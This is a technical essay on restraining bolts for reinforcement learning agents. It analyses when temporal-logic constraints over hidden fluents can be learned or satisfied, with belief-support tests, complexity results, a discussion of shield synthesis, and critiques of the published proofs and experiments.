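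Here the process is M′, and all states with the same q and s are merged. The strictest class of merging, model-irrelevance, requires merged states to have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each merged group. This is the independence condition, since the rewards here already depend only on q, s, the action and the next q and s. The next two classes require merged states to have the same action values, either under every policy or only under the optimal one. In the fourth class, a*-irrelevance, merged states share a best action that has the same value in all of them. In the loosest, π*-irrelevance, they need only share a best action.

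Functional dependence is the simplest case. If the children always sit at their own table, the robot's location and the item it hands over determine the fluents, so the next q depends only on q, s, a and s′. Since the robot's process is Markov in s, anything ℓ contains about the past is irrelevant to s′, and the independence condition holds. Q-learning then converges to the optimal policy under the usual assumptions that it tries every action often enough and reduces its step size suitably.

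The fluents can also be random and still meet the condition. Suppose a robot carries drinks along a fast or a slow route and spills with probability 0.1 or 0.02. It cannot perceive a spill, and the constraint allows at most one in ten deliveries. No function of the robot's features and actions gives the fluent *spill*. But whether the last delivery spilled does not affect the next one, and the automaton counts the spills, so the condition holds and Q-learning converges to an optimal policy. If only the constraint matters, the robot always takes the slow route, and its satisfaction probability is

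0.98¹⁰ + 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.984.

Letting the agent read the fluents would not increase this. The agent cannot guarantee that it satisfies the constraint here because of the spills themselves, not because they are hidden.

The door that opens at a knock is another random case. It meets the condition with (¬enter U open) ∧ ◇enter, whose automaton changes state when the door opens, but not with □(enter → open) ∧ ◇enter, whose automaton does not. So whether a world meets the condition also depends on the formula, even if the same runs satisfy both formulas.

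In some worlds the condition fails, but one action is best whatever the fluents are. One example is the door-sign world with its constraint replaced by the plain alcohol rule, so that the bolt gives a reward of 1 if no minor has received alcohol by the end. At the table, juice has a value of 1 for every guest, while beer has a value of 1 with an adult and 0 with a minor. Since juice is a best action with the same value in both cases, this is a*-irrelevance. If the robot explores with a fixed random policy, Q-learning gives juice a value of 1 and beer a value of 0.7, so the robot learns to serve juice.

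If all the guests in training are adults, however, both drinks have an estimated value of 1, and the robot may settle on beer. It would then satisfy the constraint in every training run but violate it when a child takes the seat. This is accidental satisfaction, even though a policy that surely satisfies the constraint was available.

The two-shelf example belongs to the loosest class, π*-irrelevance. At the table, only one action is possible, so it is the best one for both cartons, but its value is 1 for one carton and 0 for the other. A memoryless policy on q and s is optimal, but Q-learning doesn't find it. When the independence condition fails, a particular algorithm may therefore not learn a good policy even if one exists.

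In the last case, the fluents determine which action is best, as in the original door-sign world, and no memoryless policy on q and s does as well as one that reads ℓ. Q-learning values beer at 0.7 and juice at 0.3, so it chooses beer. If 90% of the guests in training had been minors, it would have chosen juice, and that policy would satisfy the constraint only 30% of the time in a world where 30% are minors.

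| How the hidden fluents matter | Class of merging | Is a policy on (q, s) as good as one that reads ℓ? | Q-learning on (q, s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent features and actions determine them | model-irrelevance | yes | converges to an optimal policy |
| Random, but they do not affect the next q and s | model-irrelevance | yes | converges to an optimal policy |
| They matter, but one action is best and has the same value for all of them | a*-irrelevance | yes | learns a best action if training covers all the relevant fluents |
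| They matter, and one action is best but its value varies | π*-irrelevance | yes | can learn to violate the constraint every time |
| Different fluents require different actions | none | no | learns a compromise that depends on training |

Rewards also affect which row a problem belongs in. If the robot earned a task reward of 0.2 for selling a beer, the best choice would be beer for an adult and juice for a minor. The alcohol rule would then move from the third row to the last, even though the world and the constraint are the same. Always serving juice would still be the best memoryless policy, with an expected reward of 1, compared with 0.9 for always serving beer. If the task reward were above 0.3, always serving beer would be better.

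### Repairing the automaton state

If the independence condition fails, the bolt's designer can restore it by sending the agent a little more information. In the door-sign world, one bit is enough. The bolt splits "waiting" into "waiting, guest is a minor" and "waiting, guest is an adult". The robot then has different inputs at the table in the two cases, so a memoryless policy can always succeed.

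A general procedure finds a sufficient set of labels. It starts by giving every fluent configuration the same label. It then gives different labels to any two configurations that share a label but lead to different probabilities for the next q, s and label, for some current q, s and action. It repeats this until no label needs splitting. With finitely many configurations this must end, at worst when every configuration has its own label and the bolt hides nothing. The pair of q and the label then meets the independence condition by construction. In the door-sign world, the first round separates configurations where *minor* is true from those where it is false, because juice leads to "correct" in one case and to "wrong" in the other. The procedure never separates configurations by *juice* or *beer*, because these describe only the step that has just ended.

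The agent needs no change. Favorito (2022), in *Automata-Theoretic Techniques for Reasoning and Learning in Linear-Time Temporal Logics*, points out that the agent can use any encoding that keeps the automaton states distinct, and pairs of q and a label are simply a larger set of codes.

The repair can also do more than the agent's memory can. Suppose the sign on the door is blank:

| Door sign | Policy on (q, s) | Policy on the history of q and s | Policy on (q, s) after the repair |
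|---|---|---|---|
| readable | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| blank | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

A policy that is optimal in the sense of Theorem 6 can be far from reliable. With a blank sign, the theorem's conclusion holds because no allowed policy does better than 0.7, but the agent still breaks the rule on 30% of evenings.

The designer can sometimes achieve the same thing just by rewriting the formula. In the door-sign world, exactly the same runs satisfy

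(◇minor ∧ ◇juice) ∨ (□¬minor ∧ ◇beer),

because the guest's age group does not change after the robot passes the sign. The automaton for this formula has to record whether *minor* has ever been true, so its state differs between the two cases when the robot reaches the table.

Both repairs weaken some advantages of the original design. De Giacomo and colleagues stress that sending q does not reveal the fluents, but the additional label reveals one of them. The designer must also know at least which hidden properties last and which affect the outcome, while the original bolt did not require this. Without this knowledge, the designer could send every fluent, but the agent would then have many more inputs to learn about.

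### How the claim changed between 2018 and 2022

The first version of the theorem, in *Reinforcement Learning for LTLf/LDLf Goals* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), came with a stronger guarantee. The paper states that an optimal policy, "although not depending on" the fluents, "is guaranteed to satisfy" the formulas. The example of the adult and the minor in randomly assigned seats contradicts this, because even the best policy there succeeds only half the time. The paper notes that leaving out the fluents may exclude policies with a better reward. It accepts this loss to keep the agent unchanged, but does not connect it with the guarantee.

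In that version, the allowed policies had the form S* → A, so they used only the history of the agent's features. The policies the agent learned had the form Q × S → A. Neither class contains the other. A policy on q and s can use information about the fluents that never appears in the history of s, as with the door that the agent cannot see, while a policy on the history of s can use the door sign, which the current q and s no longer record. The 2019 version changed the allowed policies to (Q × S)* → A, so they now receive q as well. The learned policies still cannot use past features that the current q and s do not record, as in the door-sign example.

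The 2019 paper also dropped the guarantee and explicitly made no claim of hard satisfaction, even after training. Favorito, one of its authors, presented the theorem again in his 2022 doctoral thesis. The proof uses the same equation and the same inference from the fact that one can compute q′ from q and ℓ′. For the two lemmas, the thesis gives only the proof "By construction". Its discussion states that the agent is not guaranteed to satisfy the specification, because this depends on the agent's capabilities.

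That explanation covers the case where no policy could succeed, but not the door sign, where the agent has the capability and the method still misses the policy that uses it. Both the 2018 paper and the thesis leave to future work the question of which theoretical properties make the separation of features effective. A search found no published correction of the proof, but one may exist.

### Whether the problem is partially observable

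Favorito also argues that a restrained agent does not face a partially observable Markov decision process. In such a process, he writes, the agent cannot directly access the features needed to evaluate the formula and can only estimate them from its observations. With a restraining bolt, the features "remain visible but are simply not used by the RL agent".

The argument is right about the system as a whole. A designer can add some of the fluents to q, as in the repair above, only because sensors in the system detect them.

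From the agent's side, however, the problem is partially observable, because that depends only on the information the policy can use, even if another device has more. Here the state is (q, s, ℓ), the observation is (q, s), and the allowed policies are functions of the observation history, as in the standard definition. According to the 2019 paper itself, the agent "cannot see" the features on which the bolt's rewards depend. The door sign example also fits Favorito's description of the partially observable case, because the robot can infer the guest's age from an earlier observation.

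The distinction matters because the theory of partially observable processes would lead us to doubt Lemma 5. In that theory, an optimal policy generally needs memory or a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states that summarizes the past. *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021) starts with a policy that depends on the whole sequence of past beliefs. It removes this dependence on memory by combining the automaton with the belief instead of the current observation. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the combined process is much harder to solve than M_q.

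In the door-sign world, a belief at the table would be certain either that the guest is a minor or that the guest is an adult, so a memoryless policy on q, s and the belief would always serve the right drink. But computing a belief requires a model of how the hidden properties behave, and a restrained agent starts without one. It would have to learn the model, or learn from the rewards alone to remember the sign.

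## Proofs that some constraints cannot be satisfied

A robot that remembers the sign on the door always serves the right drink. If the sign is blank, no policy succeeds on more than 70% of evenings, no matter how much the robot remembers or how long it trains. A constraint can be impossible to satisfy because the agent cannot bring about what the constraint requires, or because it cannot tell apart situations that require different actions.

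### Lack of control and lack of information

De Giacomo and colleagues' remark that you can't teach pigs to fly best fits cases where an agent lacks the control needed to satisfy a constraint. For example, a designer could require a robot to give every guest a snack in a house without snacks. The robot would fail even if it could observe every fluent.

This suggests a way to measure the two causes separately. Let V_all be the highest satisfaction probability of any policy that reads the fluents as well as s and q, and let V_own be the highest for any policy that uses only the history of s and q. Then 1 − V_all is the loss from lack of control, and V_all − V_own is the loss from lack of information. The second loss is never negative, because a policy can ignore the fluents.

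| Constraint | V_all | V_own | Loss from lack of control | Loss from lack of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A snack for every guest, in a house without snacks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| At most one spill in ten deliveries | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Wine for the adult and none for the minor, random seats | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The right drink, blank door sign | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| The same, with a grip that drops one drink in ten | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.27 |

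More sensors, or more information in the automaton state, can raise V_own to at most V_all. Raising V_all requires changing what the robot can do or relaxing the constraint. Under the independence condition the two values are equal, so any failure under the best policy comes from a lack of control.

### A bound for situations that look alike

Suppose the world is in hidden situation 1 with probability p and in hidden situation 2 with probability 1 − p. Whatever the agent does, it receives the same inputs in both situations until it has to commit to an action, and no action lets it satisfy the constraint in both. Then every policy satisfies the constraint with probability at most the larger of p and 1 − p.

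To prove this, let x be the probability that the agent commits to an action that suits situation 1. Its choice can depend only on its inputs and on its own randomness, which are the same in both situations, so x is the same in both. Since no action suits both, the agent picks an action that suits situation 2 with probability at most 1 − x. The satisfaction probability is therefore at most

px + (1 − p)(1 − x).

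This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it cannot exceed the larger of them.

The bound gives 0.5 for the randomly assigned seats and 0.7 for the blank sign. In the proof, the inputs include q and any rewards the agent receives. Memory doesn't help because the history is the same in every situation, and randomness only produces an average. The agent can reach the bound by learning from training which situation is more common.

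The loss grows quickly when the agent faces the same problem repeatedly. If the robot must serve ten guests the right drink and their ages are independent, it can satisfy the constraint with probability at most 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03.

Imperfect clues raise the bound without removing it. Suppose that 80% of minors and 20% of adults ask for something sweet, and the robot can hear them. It should then serve juice to a guest who asks for something sweet and beer to anyone else, which is right with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.8. In general, if the agent receives the clue o with probability P₁(o) in situation 1 and P₂(o) in situation 2, the bound is

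Σ max(p · P₁(o), (1 − p) · P₂(o)), summed over all clues o.

Several independent clues bring this closer to 1. It never reaches 1 as long as some combination of clues can occur in both situations.

### Why prohibitions are easier than duties

The bound requires that no single action satisfies the constraint in both situations. Under the plain alcohol rule, the cautious action, serving juice, satisfies it in both. If the constraint instead requires serving beer to adults and juice to minors, neither drink satisfies it in both situations.

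Prohibitions usually have a cautious action because an agent can satisfy them by doing nothing. This doesn't work if the agent has to act, like a vehicle without brakes that must steer left or right. Some duties also have a cautious action because they require the same action in every situation, such as offering water to every guest.

An agent can also satisfy some duties by doing several things in turn. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, u and i, and one output, o. The controller sets o after receiving the current inputs, and it decides when to stop. If u is true at the last step, o must have equalled i at some step. If u is false at the last step, i or o must have been true at some step. A controller that receives both inputs can finish in one step, but one that cannot observe u needs two.

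The difficulty arises when i is false at the first step. If the controller stops there, o must be false if u is true, and true if u is false. If it continues, it can set o to false at the first step and true at the second, which satisfies both requirements whether u is true or false. Similarly, a robot that must bring each guest a meal they can eat could bring both the vegetarian dish and the meat dish. The robot in the door-sign world can't do this, because the formula applies to the first drink it serves. The bound therefore applies only where the agent can't make up for a wrong choice later.

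### An exact test for prohibitions

One can determine exactly whether some policy surely satisfies a prohibition. The test uses the belief support, the set of configurations still possible given everything the agent has observed. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) defines it as the set of states with positive probability under the agent's belief. In the restraining bolt setting, a configuration is a triple (s, ℓ, q). Since the agent receives s and q, the members of a belief support B differ only in ℓ.

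When the agent takes action a and receives new inputs s′ and q′, the updated support is

B′ = all configurations with inputs s′ and q′ that can follow some member of B under action a.

This calculation requires a list of the possible transitions but not their probabilities. A run satisfies a prohibition exactly when its automaton never enters a failure state, so the test goes as follows:

1. List every belief support that can arise, and discard those in which q is a failure state.
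2. For each support still on the list, look for an action after which the updated support is on the list whatever inputs the agent receives. If there is no such action, discard the support.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass discards nothing.

A policy that surely satisfies the constraint exists if and only if the initial belief support is still on the list. If it is, the agent can track its belief support and always take an action found in step 2, so it never enters a failure state.

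For the other direction, we prove that from a support discarded in pass n, every policy has a possible run that reaches a failure state within n steps. This is clear for supports discarded in step 1. For a support discarded later, whichever action the policy takes, some possible input leads to a support discarded in an earlier pass. Every member of that support can occur after those inputs, so the same argument applies from there. As with the alcohol rule, this also rules out satisfying the constraint with probability 1.

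One example is a cart without brakes that rolls toward a fork, where it must turn into the left or right lane. One lane contains a pit, and the cart perceives only its own location. The constraint is that the cart never falls into the pit. In a second version, the cart can scan as it approaches the fork. If it does, its input at the fork includes which side the pit is on.

| Belief support | Without scanning | With scanning |
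|---|---|---|
| in the pit | discarded in step 1 | discarded in step 1 |
| in the lane without the pit | kept | kept |
| at the fork, pit on the left | cannot arise | kept, because the cart can turn right |
| at the fork, pit on the right | cannot arise | kept, because the cart can turn left |
| at the fork, pit on either side | discarded in pass 1 | discarded in pass 1 |
| on the approach, pit on either side | discarded in pass 2 | kept, because the cart can scan |

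Without scanning, the test discards the starting support, so no policy is certain to avoid the pit. If the pit is equally likely to be on either side, the bound shows that the best policy avoids it half the time. With scanning, the test also produces a policy, which is to scan and then turn away from the pit.

The passes are necessary because the cart can already be in danger on the approach, where no action makes it fall immediately, wherever the pit is. Checking each hidden configuration separately is also not enough. At the fork, the cart could avoid the pit if it knew which side the pit was on, but it cannot guarantee its safety when the support contains both configurations.

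Suppose the cart has brakes and can wait at the fork. The support "at the fork, pit on either side" then stays on the list, since waiting leads back to it. Stopping there forever is certain to satisfy the prohibition, but it does not satisfy a duty to get past the fork. For duties, the calculation instead starts with the supports in which every member satisfies the formula, and repeatedly adds supports from which some action is certain to lead to one already on the list. If the cart cannot scan, the calculation never adds the fork support, so the cart cannot be certain of satisfying the duty.

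The test is strict because it ignores how likely each possibility is. If the scan is wrong 1% of the time, both sides remain possible after any reading, so the test gives the same result as it would without scanning. But a cart that acts on the scan avoids the pit with probability 0.99. A failed test therefore shows only that no policy can rule out a violation, not that violations are frequent.

Passing the test guarantees only that some policy that uses the history of inputs can satisfy the constraints. A memoryless policy on s and q may still fail, as in the door-sign world.

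### Controllability and observability

Control theorists found the same two causes of failure in the 1980s. They studied discrete-event systems, such as factory lines, which move from state to state through events like "machine starts" or "part arrives". A supervisor observes some of these events and can prevent some of them. In the restraining bolt setting, the agent's policy acts as the supervisor, since the bolt observes the fluents but cannot block an action.

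Lin and Wonham (1988), in *On observability of discrete-event systems*, determined when a supervisor exists that respects the limits on both what it can control and what it can observe. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013) state the result in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*: a supervisor can produce exactly a desired set of event sequences, without getting stuck, if and only if the set is controllable and observable.

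A set of sequences is controllable if events that the supervisor cannot prevent never lead from an allowed sequence to a forbidden one. It is observable if sequences that look alike have the same allowed continuations. Suppose two allowed sequences, t and t′, contain the same observed events in the same order. If an event is allowed after t and can happen after t′, it must also be allowed after t′. The definition adds a similar condition on which complete sequences count as finished.

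The alcohol rule fails the second condition because "an adult sits down" and "a minor sits down" look alike to the robot, but serving beer is allowed only after the first. By the theorem, no policy can produce exactly the behaviour that the rule allows. A policy that never serves beer still satisfies the rule, because it produces only some of the allowed behaviour. The test with belief supports checks whether a policy stays within the allowed behaviour, so it doesn't require the policy to produce all of it.

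Cai and colleagues point out that there is not always a largest part of the allowed behaviour that the supervisor can produce, because combining two observable sets can give a set that is not observable. Suppose that a narrow corridor connects a kitchen to a party, and a waiter and a robot must not both enter it. The supervisor can lock the kitchen door and can hold the robot back, but it cannot detect whether the waiter has entered. It can safely leave the door unlocked and hold the robot back, or lock the door and let the robot through. Allowing everything that either arrangement allows would mean an unlocked door and a moving robot, so the waiter and the robot could meet. Neither arrangement allows everything the other does, so the designer has to choose.

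Cai and colleagues propose a stricter condition, relative observability, which compares look-alike sequences within a fixed larger set. Combining two sets that meet this condition gives another that meets it, so a largest one always exists. However, the condition excludes some workable solutions. In the corridor example, if the fixed set contains every allowed sequence, only the arrangement with the unlocked door meets the condition.

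### Games with an opponent who hides things

The sure version of the problem is also a game in which the agent chooses actions and an opponent chooses what happens next. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007) prove in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* that the agent can surely win a game with hidden states if and only if it can surely win a second game with no hidden states. Each state of the second game is a belief support, which is a set of states the original game could be in. Reif used a similar construction for safety objectives in 1984, and Chatterjee and colleagues extended it to a much wider class of goals.

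Their theorem applies to goals stated in terms of what the agent observes. They warn that games are harder to solve when the agent cannot observe the goal. A constraint on hidden fluents appears to be such a goal, but the bolt sends the agent the automaton state q, which shows whether the constraint currently holds. This simplifies the mathematics as well as the learning.

Winning surely and winning with probability 1 can differ for goals that the agent must eventually reach. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example that works like a guessing game. An opponent hides a coin in one hand, the agent guesses which, and after a wrong guess the opponent hides it again. No strategy wins surely, since every guess could be wrong. A deterministic strategy can guess wrong forever against an opponent who predicts it. But an agent that guesses at random wins each round with probability ½ whatever the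 opponent does, so it eventually wins with probability 1.

Randomness helps here because of the opponent. If the coin's location were random instead, always guessing "left" would also win with probability 1. A restrained agent usually faces chance rather than an opponent, so the gap between deterministic and randomized strategies in these games may overstate how much the agent needs randomness.

### Removing hidden fluents from a formula

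A designer may have only a formula and no model of the world. In *LTLf and LDLf Synthesis Under Partial Observability*, De Giacomo and Vardi (2016) showed how to decide whether a strategy exists that satisfies a formula in either language whatever values the hidden variables take. One of their two methods builds belief supports from the formula's automaton. The other turns the formula into an equivalent requirement on what the agent can observe, in three steps:

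1. Negate the formula, which gives an automaton that accepts the violations.
2. Delete the hidden variables from this automaton. It now accepts every observable sequence that might be a violation.
3. Take the complement, which accepts the observable sequences that are certain to satisfy the original formula.

For the alcohol rule, □ ¬(alcohol ∧ minor), the violations are the sequences in which both fluents are true at some step. Suppose the agent observes *alcohol* but not *minor*. Deleting *minor* from these sequences gives all those in which the agent serves alcohol at some step, since any recipient might be a minor. Taking the complement gives the cautious policy □ ¬alcohol, or "never serve alcohol".

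However, the same steps show that no strategy can guarantee that each guest is served the right drink. Serving either juice or beer might violate this duty, and serving nothing certainly does. After step 2 the automaton therefore accepts every observable sequence, so its complement accepts none.

The method allows the hidden variables to take any values at any step. If the world is more regular, for instance because guests do not change age, the designer has to add this to the formula as an assumption. The strategies also do not receive the automaton state q. Adding q as an observable variable can make an impossible task possible. Under the greeting rule, for example, the robot could use the state "minor greeted" to determine which guests may have wine.

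### The cost of finding out

With hidden information, even a small world can have a very large number of belief supports. Ten true-or-false fluents have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations, and any of the 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1 non-empty sets of these could be a belief support. Most may never arise, but in the worst case exponential growth is unavoidable. Chatterjee and colleagues report that deciding whether an agent can surely reach a goal takes polynomial time if the agent perceives everything. They credit Reif with showing that the problem is EXPTIME-complete with hidden states, which means every algorithm for it needs exponential time on some instances.

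If the agent can win when many configurations are possible, it can also win when only some of them are. An algorithm therefore needs to store only the largest winning sets of configurations, as Chatterjee and colleagues' algorithm does.

The problem is harder when the input is a formula rather than a model of the world. De Giacomo and Vardi prove that it is then 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula in the worst case. It is also 2EXPTIME-complete when nothing is hidden. This is consistent with the result about games because a short formula can describe a huge automaton, and this blowup already dominates the running time. Chatterjee and colleagues make the same point about an earlier claim that imperfect information does not make the problem harder.

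Some instances can still be solved in practice, despite the worst case. Tabajara and Vardi (2020), in *LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability*, implemented both methods of De Giacomo and Vardi. Alon and colleagues' program builds belief supports only when the search reaches them, and they report that it is much faster than the 2020 tools.

If there is a deadline, a computer could in principle answer questions about probabilities by trying every deterministic policy, because an agent has only finitely many. But Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that finding the best expected reward before a deadline is PSPACE-complete if the deadline is no longer than the number of states. No known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time.

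Without a deadline, there are infinitely many policies and no limit on how much memory a good one needs. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide, for every partially observable decision process, whether some policy reaches a goal with more than a given probability. Gimbert and Oualhadj proved in 2010 that no algorithm can decide whether policies can reach the goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1, even for an agent that observes nothing. The agent that knocks at the hidden door without q is a simple case of this kind.

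| Question about policies on the history of inputs | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| Can one surely avoid all failure states? | at most exponential in the number of configurations |
| Can one surely reach a goal? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can one exceed a given probability of reaching a goal before a short deadline? | PSPACE-complete |
| Can one exceed a given probability of reaching a goal, with no deadline? | undecidable |
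| Can policies get arbitrarily close to probability 1, with no deadline? | undecidable |

Undecidability rules out a general algorithm, but it can still be possible to prove that a constraint cannot be satisfied in a particular world. For the randomly assigned seats and the blank door sign, the bound for look-alike situations gives such a proof in a few lines.

### Computing belief supports for larger worlds

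Carr and colleagues used belief supports to build shields, which are filters that remove unsafe actions before a learning agent chooses one. At each step, the shield updates the belief support and allows only actions that keep it among the winning supports. The agent can learn with any algorithm, because every policy the shield allows avoids the forbidden states. As in the test above, the designer needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

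To reduce the exponential computation, Carr and colleagues divide the world into parts and compute a shield for each. Their Obstacle task is a maze in which the agent perceives only whether it is in a trap, at the exit or somewhere else. They divide the maze into quadrants. The model of each quadrant also includes the states one step outside it, which count as end points. During a run, each shield tracks the part of the belief support that lies in its own quadrant, and the agent may take only actions that all the shields allow. Carr and colleagues prove by induction that no run under these combined shields enters a forbidden state.

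The proof alone does not guarantee that an allowed action always remains. Suppose we divide the cart's track so that the approach and the fork are in different parts. The shield for the approach treats the fork as an end point and lets the cart roll on without scanning. At the fork, the other shield then has no safe action to allow. Carr and colleagues deal with such boundaries by computing each shield from a deliberately large set of states in which the agent might enter its part of the world. This is cautious, so the method can miss a shield that exists for the whole world. Unlike the exact test, it therefore cannot show that a constraint is impossible to satisfy.

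The other tasks are Refuel, in which a rover must not run out of energy; Evade, in which the agent escapes from a faster robot; and Intercept, in which it has to catch one. The table shows some of the results under a time limit of 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

| Task and size | States in the whole model | Time for a single shield (s) | States in a part | Time for the divided shields (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
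| Obstacle(6) | 37 | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Obstacle(10) | 101 | 598 | 50 | 55 |
| Obstacle(16) | 257 | 6,314 | 101 | 1,504 |
| Obstacle(20) | 401 | over the limit | 145 | 1,605 |
| Evade(6,2) | 4,232 | 142 | 1,833 | 120 |
| Evade(8,2) | 10,368 | 1,510 | 2,501 | 213 |
| Evade(16,2) | not given | over the limit | 14,501 | 9,601 |
| Intercept(16,1) | 49,235 | over the limit | 10,032 | 4,601 |

Dividing the world clearly helps once the tasks are large. Carr and colleagues claim to handle worlds "two orders of magnitude larger" than existing methods can, but the published model sizes support a factor of only about five. The largest model for which the computation of a single shield finished has 10,368 states, and the largest model of known size with divided shields has 49,235.

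The number of states is also a poor guide to how long a shield takes to compute. A single shield took four times as long for the Obstacle maze, with 101 states, as for the Evade task, with 4,232. This is probably because the maze gives the agent only three different observations, so many more sets of locations remain possible.

Carr and colleagues then trained agents with five deep reinforcement learning methods:

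| | Average violations during training | Average violations after training | Successful runs during training | Successful runs after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 | 25% | 40% |
| Single shield | 0 | 0 | 90% | 95% |
| Divided shields | 0 | 0 | 75% | 95% |

Even after training, the unshielded agents often violated the constraint, and they reached their goals less often than the shielded agents. The shielded agents never violated it, which confirms that the programs work as the proofs require. This result gives little evidence about a world that differs from its model, because the same software, a model checker named Storm, provided both the simulated world and the shields. Carr and colleagues acknowledge that a shielded agent may violate the constraint if the model's list of possible transitions is wrong.

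A restraining bolt does not include such a list, so a restrained agent has to approximate the belief support from experience, for example by learning from a window of its recent inputs. With this approximation, the guarantee no longer holds.

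## Simulation experiments with restraining bolts

A restrained agent has no list of possible transitions, so only experiments can show whether it learns to satisfy a constraint. De Giacomo and colleagues trained such agents in four simulated worlds: the arcade game Breakout, the children's game Sapientino, a grid modelled on the video game Minecraft, and the cocktail party. They left the fluents out of the agent's input in all four. But an agent can sometimes work out a fluent from what it perceives and does, so the results mean different things depending on whether that was possible.

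### How the experiments worked

A simulator replaced the real world, and the agent and the bolt each read the simulator's state through their own virtual sensors. The agent represented its state as two integers, one encoding s and the other q.

In the simulator, the agent and the bolt always made their observations at the same moment. Favorito calls this one of the strongest assumptions in the work and says it makes the "next" operator hard to use, since "next" refers to the following sample. He proposes a clock that selects which moments the bolt considers.

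The agents learned with n-step Sarsa, using n = 100, a discount factor of 0.999 and an exploration rate of 0.2, so they took a random action about one time in five. De Giacomo and colleagues report that the trend of the results was not sensitive to these settings. An episode ended when the automaton reached an accepting or failure state, or after a maximum number of actions. With only the plain alcohol rule, an episode would end immediately because the rule's automaton starts in an accepting state, but all the constraints in these experiments also required the agent to achieve something.

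The early partial rewards that the bolt gave are a form of reward shaping, which De Giacomo and colleagues describe in their 2018 paper. Each automaton state has a potential Φ(q), which is higher the closer q is to an accepting state, and each step earns an additional reward of

F = γΦ(q′) − Φ(q).

The agent gains reward when the automaton moves closer to acceptance and loses reward when it moves away. Because γ is below 1, the agent also loses a little reward when the automaton stays in the same state, for example 0.002 per step at a potential of 2.

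Shaping can leave the ranking of policies unchanged even if the hidden fluents matter. Over a run of T steps, the discounted additional rewards sum to γᵀΦ(q_T) − Φ(q₀), because the intermediate potentials cancel. If the final potential is set to 0, every run receives the same total. The 2018 paper relies on theorems about Markov decision processes for this result, but the cancellation holds without the independence condition.

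De Giacomo and colleagues stopped training at a time limit, which they chose separately for each problem so that the agent always found a policy consistent with the constraint. Their results therefore cannot show how often learning fails. The experiments also could not have included a constraint that no policy satisfies, because no time limit would have been long enough. A designer with a new bolt does not know the right limit in advance, so if the agent still breaks the constraint after an hour, the designer cannot tell whether it needs more time or will never succeed.

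The scores come from the best policy found so far, run without random actions. They leave out any violations that exploration caused during training.

| World | Agent | Training time | Full score | Do the agent's features and actions determine the fluents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sapientino, two cells of each colour | moves in four directions | 3 minutes | 14 visits | yes |
| Sapientino, three cells of each colour | turns and drives | 1 hour | 21 visits | yes |
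| Minecraft | moves in four directions | 5 minutes | 10 tasks | yes |
| Minecraft | turns and drives | 15 minutes | 10 tasks | yes |
| Cocktail party | serves two guests | 3 minutes | 4 deliveries | yes, because the seats were fixed |
| Breakout, 4 × 6 bricks | moves and fires | 5 minutes | every column, in order | no |
| Breakout, 4 × 5 bricks | moves only | 1 hour | every column, in order | no |

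The last column is an inference from the rules of each world. De Giacomo and colleagues do not classify their experiments this way.

### Sapientino and Minecraft: the automaton state as memory

In Sapientino, a small robot drives over a grid of 5 × 7 cells and beeps to signal that it is visiting a cell. Of the 35 cells, 21 are coloured, three in each of seven colours. One bolt required the robot to visit at least two cells of each colour, taking the colours in a fixed order. Another required it to visit all three cells of each colour. The robot's features were its position and, in versions where it had to turn, its heading. The fluents were the colour of the current cell and whether the robot had just beeped.

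The board stays the same, so the robot's position determines the colour, and its own action determines whether it has just beeped. This is functional dependence, so the independence condition holds. But the robot lacks memory, because its position does not show which cells it has already visited.

The automaton state supplies this missing information. In the version with three cells of each colour, if any misplaced beep breaks the constraint, the robot can have visited any subset of a colour's three cells except all of them while it works on that colour, which gives 7 possibilities. With seven colours, the automaton needs 7 × 7 = 49 states, plus one for success and one for failure. A robot that turns has 35 × 4 = 140 combinations of position and heading, so the agent has at most 140 × 51 = 7,140 different inputs to learn about. Both robots reached the full score, as the theory predicts for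 a world of this kind.

The Minecraft experiment used the same agent, with the same representation of s and learning algorithm as in Sapientino but different actions, fluents and automata. Each task was to collect resources and use tools in a set order at particular places on a grid, whose size the papers do not give. De Giacomo and colleagues trained agents on ten tasks with two kinds of bolt, one for completing a task and one that forbade collecting or using anything in the wrong place. The agents learned all ten tasks.

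This supports the claim that one agent can work with many bolts if it has a single variable for q. It provides no evidence about fluents that the agent cannot infer, because the resources and tools are at fixed places, so the agent's position and action again determine the fluents.

### The cocktail party: seats that reveal age

De Giacomo and colleagues motivate restraining bolts with the example of a cocktail party, whose fluents, such as the guests' ages, seem hidden from the robot. The robot also cannot remember who received what. Without the bolt, it would only learn to bring one item to any person by the shortest path.

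The simulator reproduced a scenario from RoboCup@Home, a competition for household robots. The experiment had two guests, two kinds of drinks and two kinds of snacks, so a full score required four deliveries. After about a minute of simulation, the robot had learned a policy that satisfied the constraint.

However, each guest always sat in the same predefined seat, so the robot could learn which items to bring to which seat without representing age. The robot's location and the item it handed over determined the recipient's age and what that person had received, so the fluents were as visible as the colours in Sapientino. The experiment also did not test the face-analysis service that De Giacomo and colleagues suggest for the bolt.

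The robot may not have needed the seats to satisfy the alcohol rule. If soft drinks never ran out, it could have served one to each guest, whoever they were. It would have needed to tell the guests apart if, for instance, it had only one soft drink and one alcoholic drink. The paper does not state the guests' ages or whether the supplies were limited, so it is unclear how much the rule about minors affected the robot's behaviour. Finding out what the robot would do if the guests changed seats would require a separate test after training.

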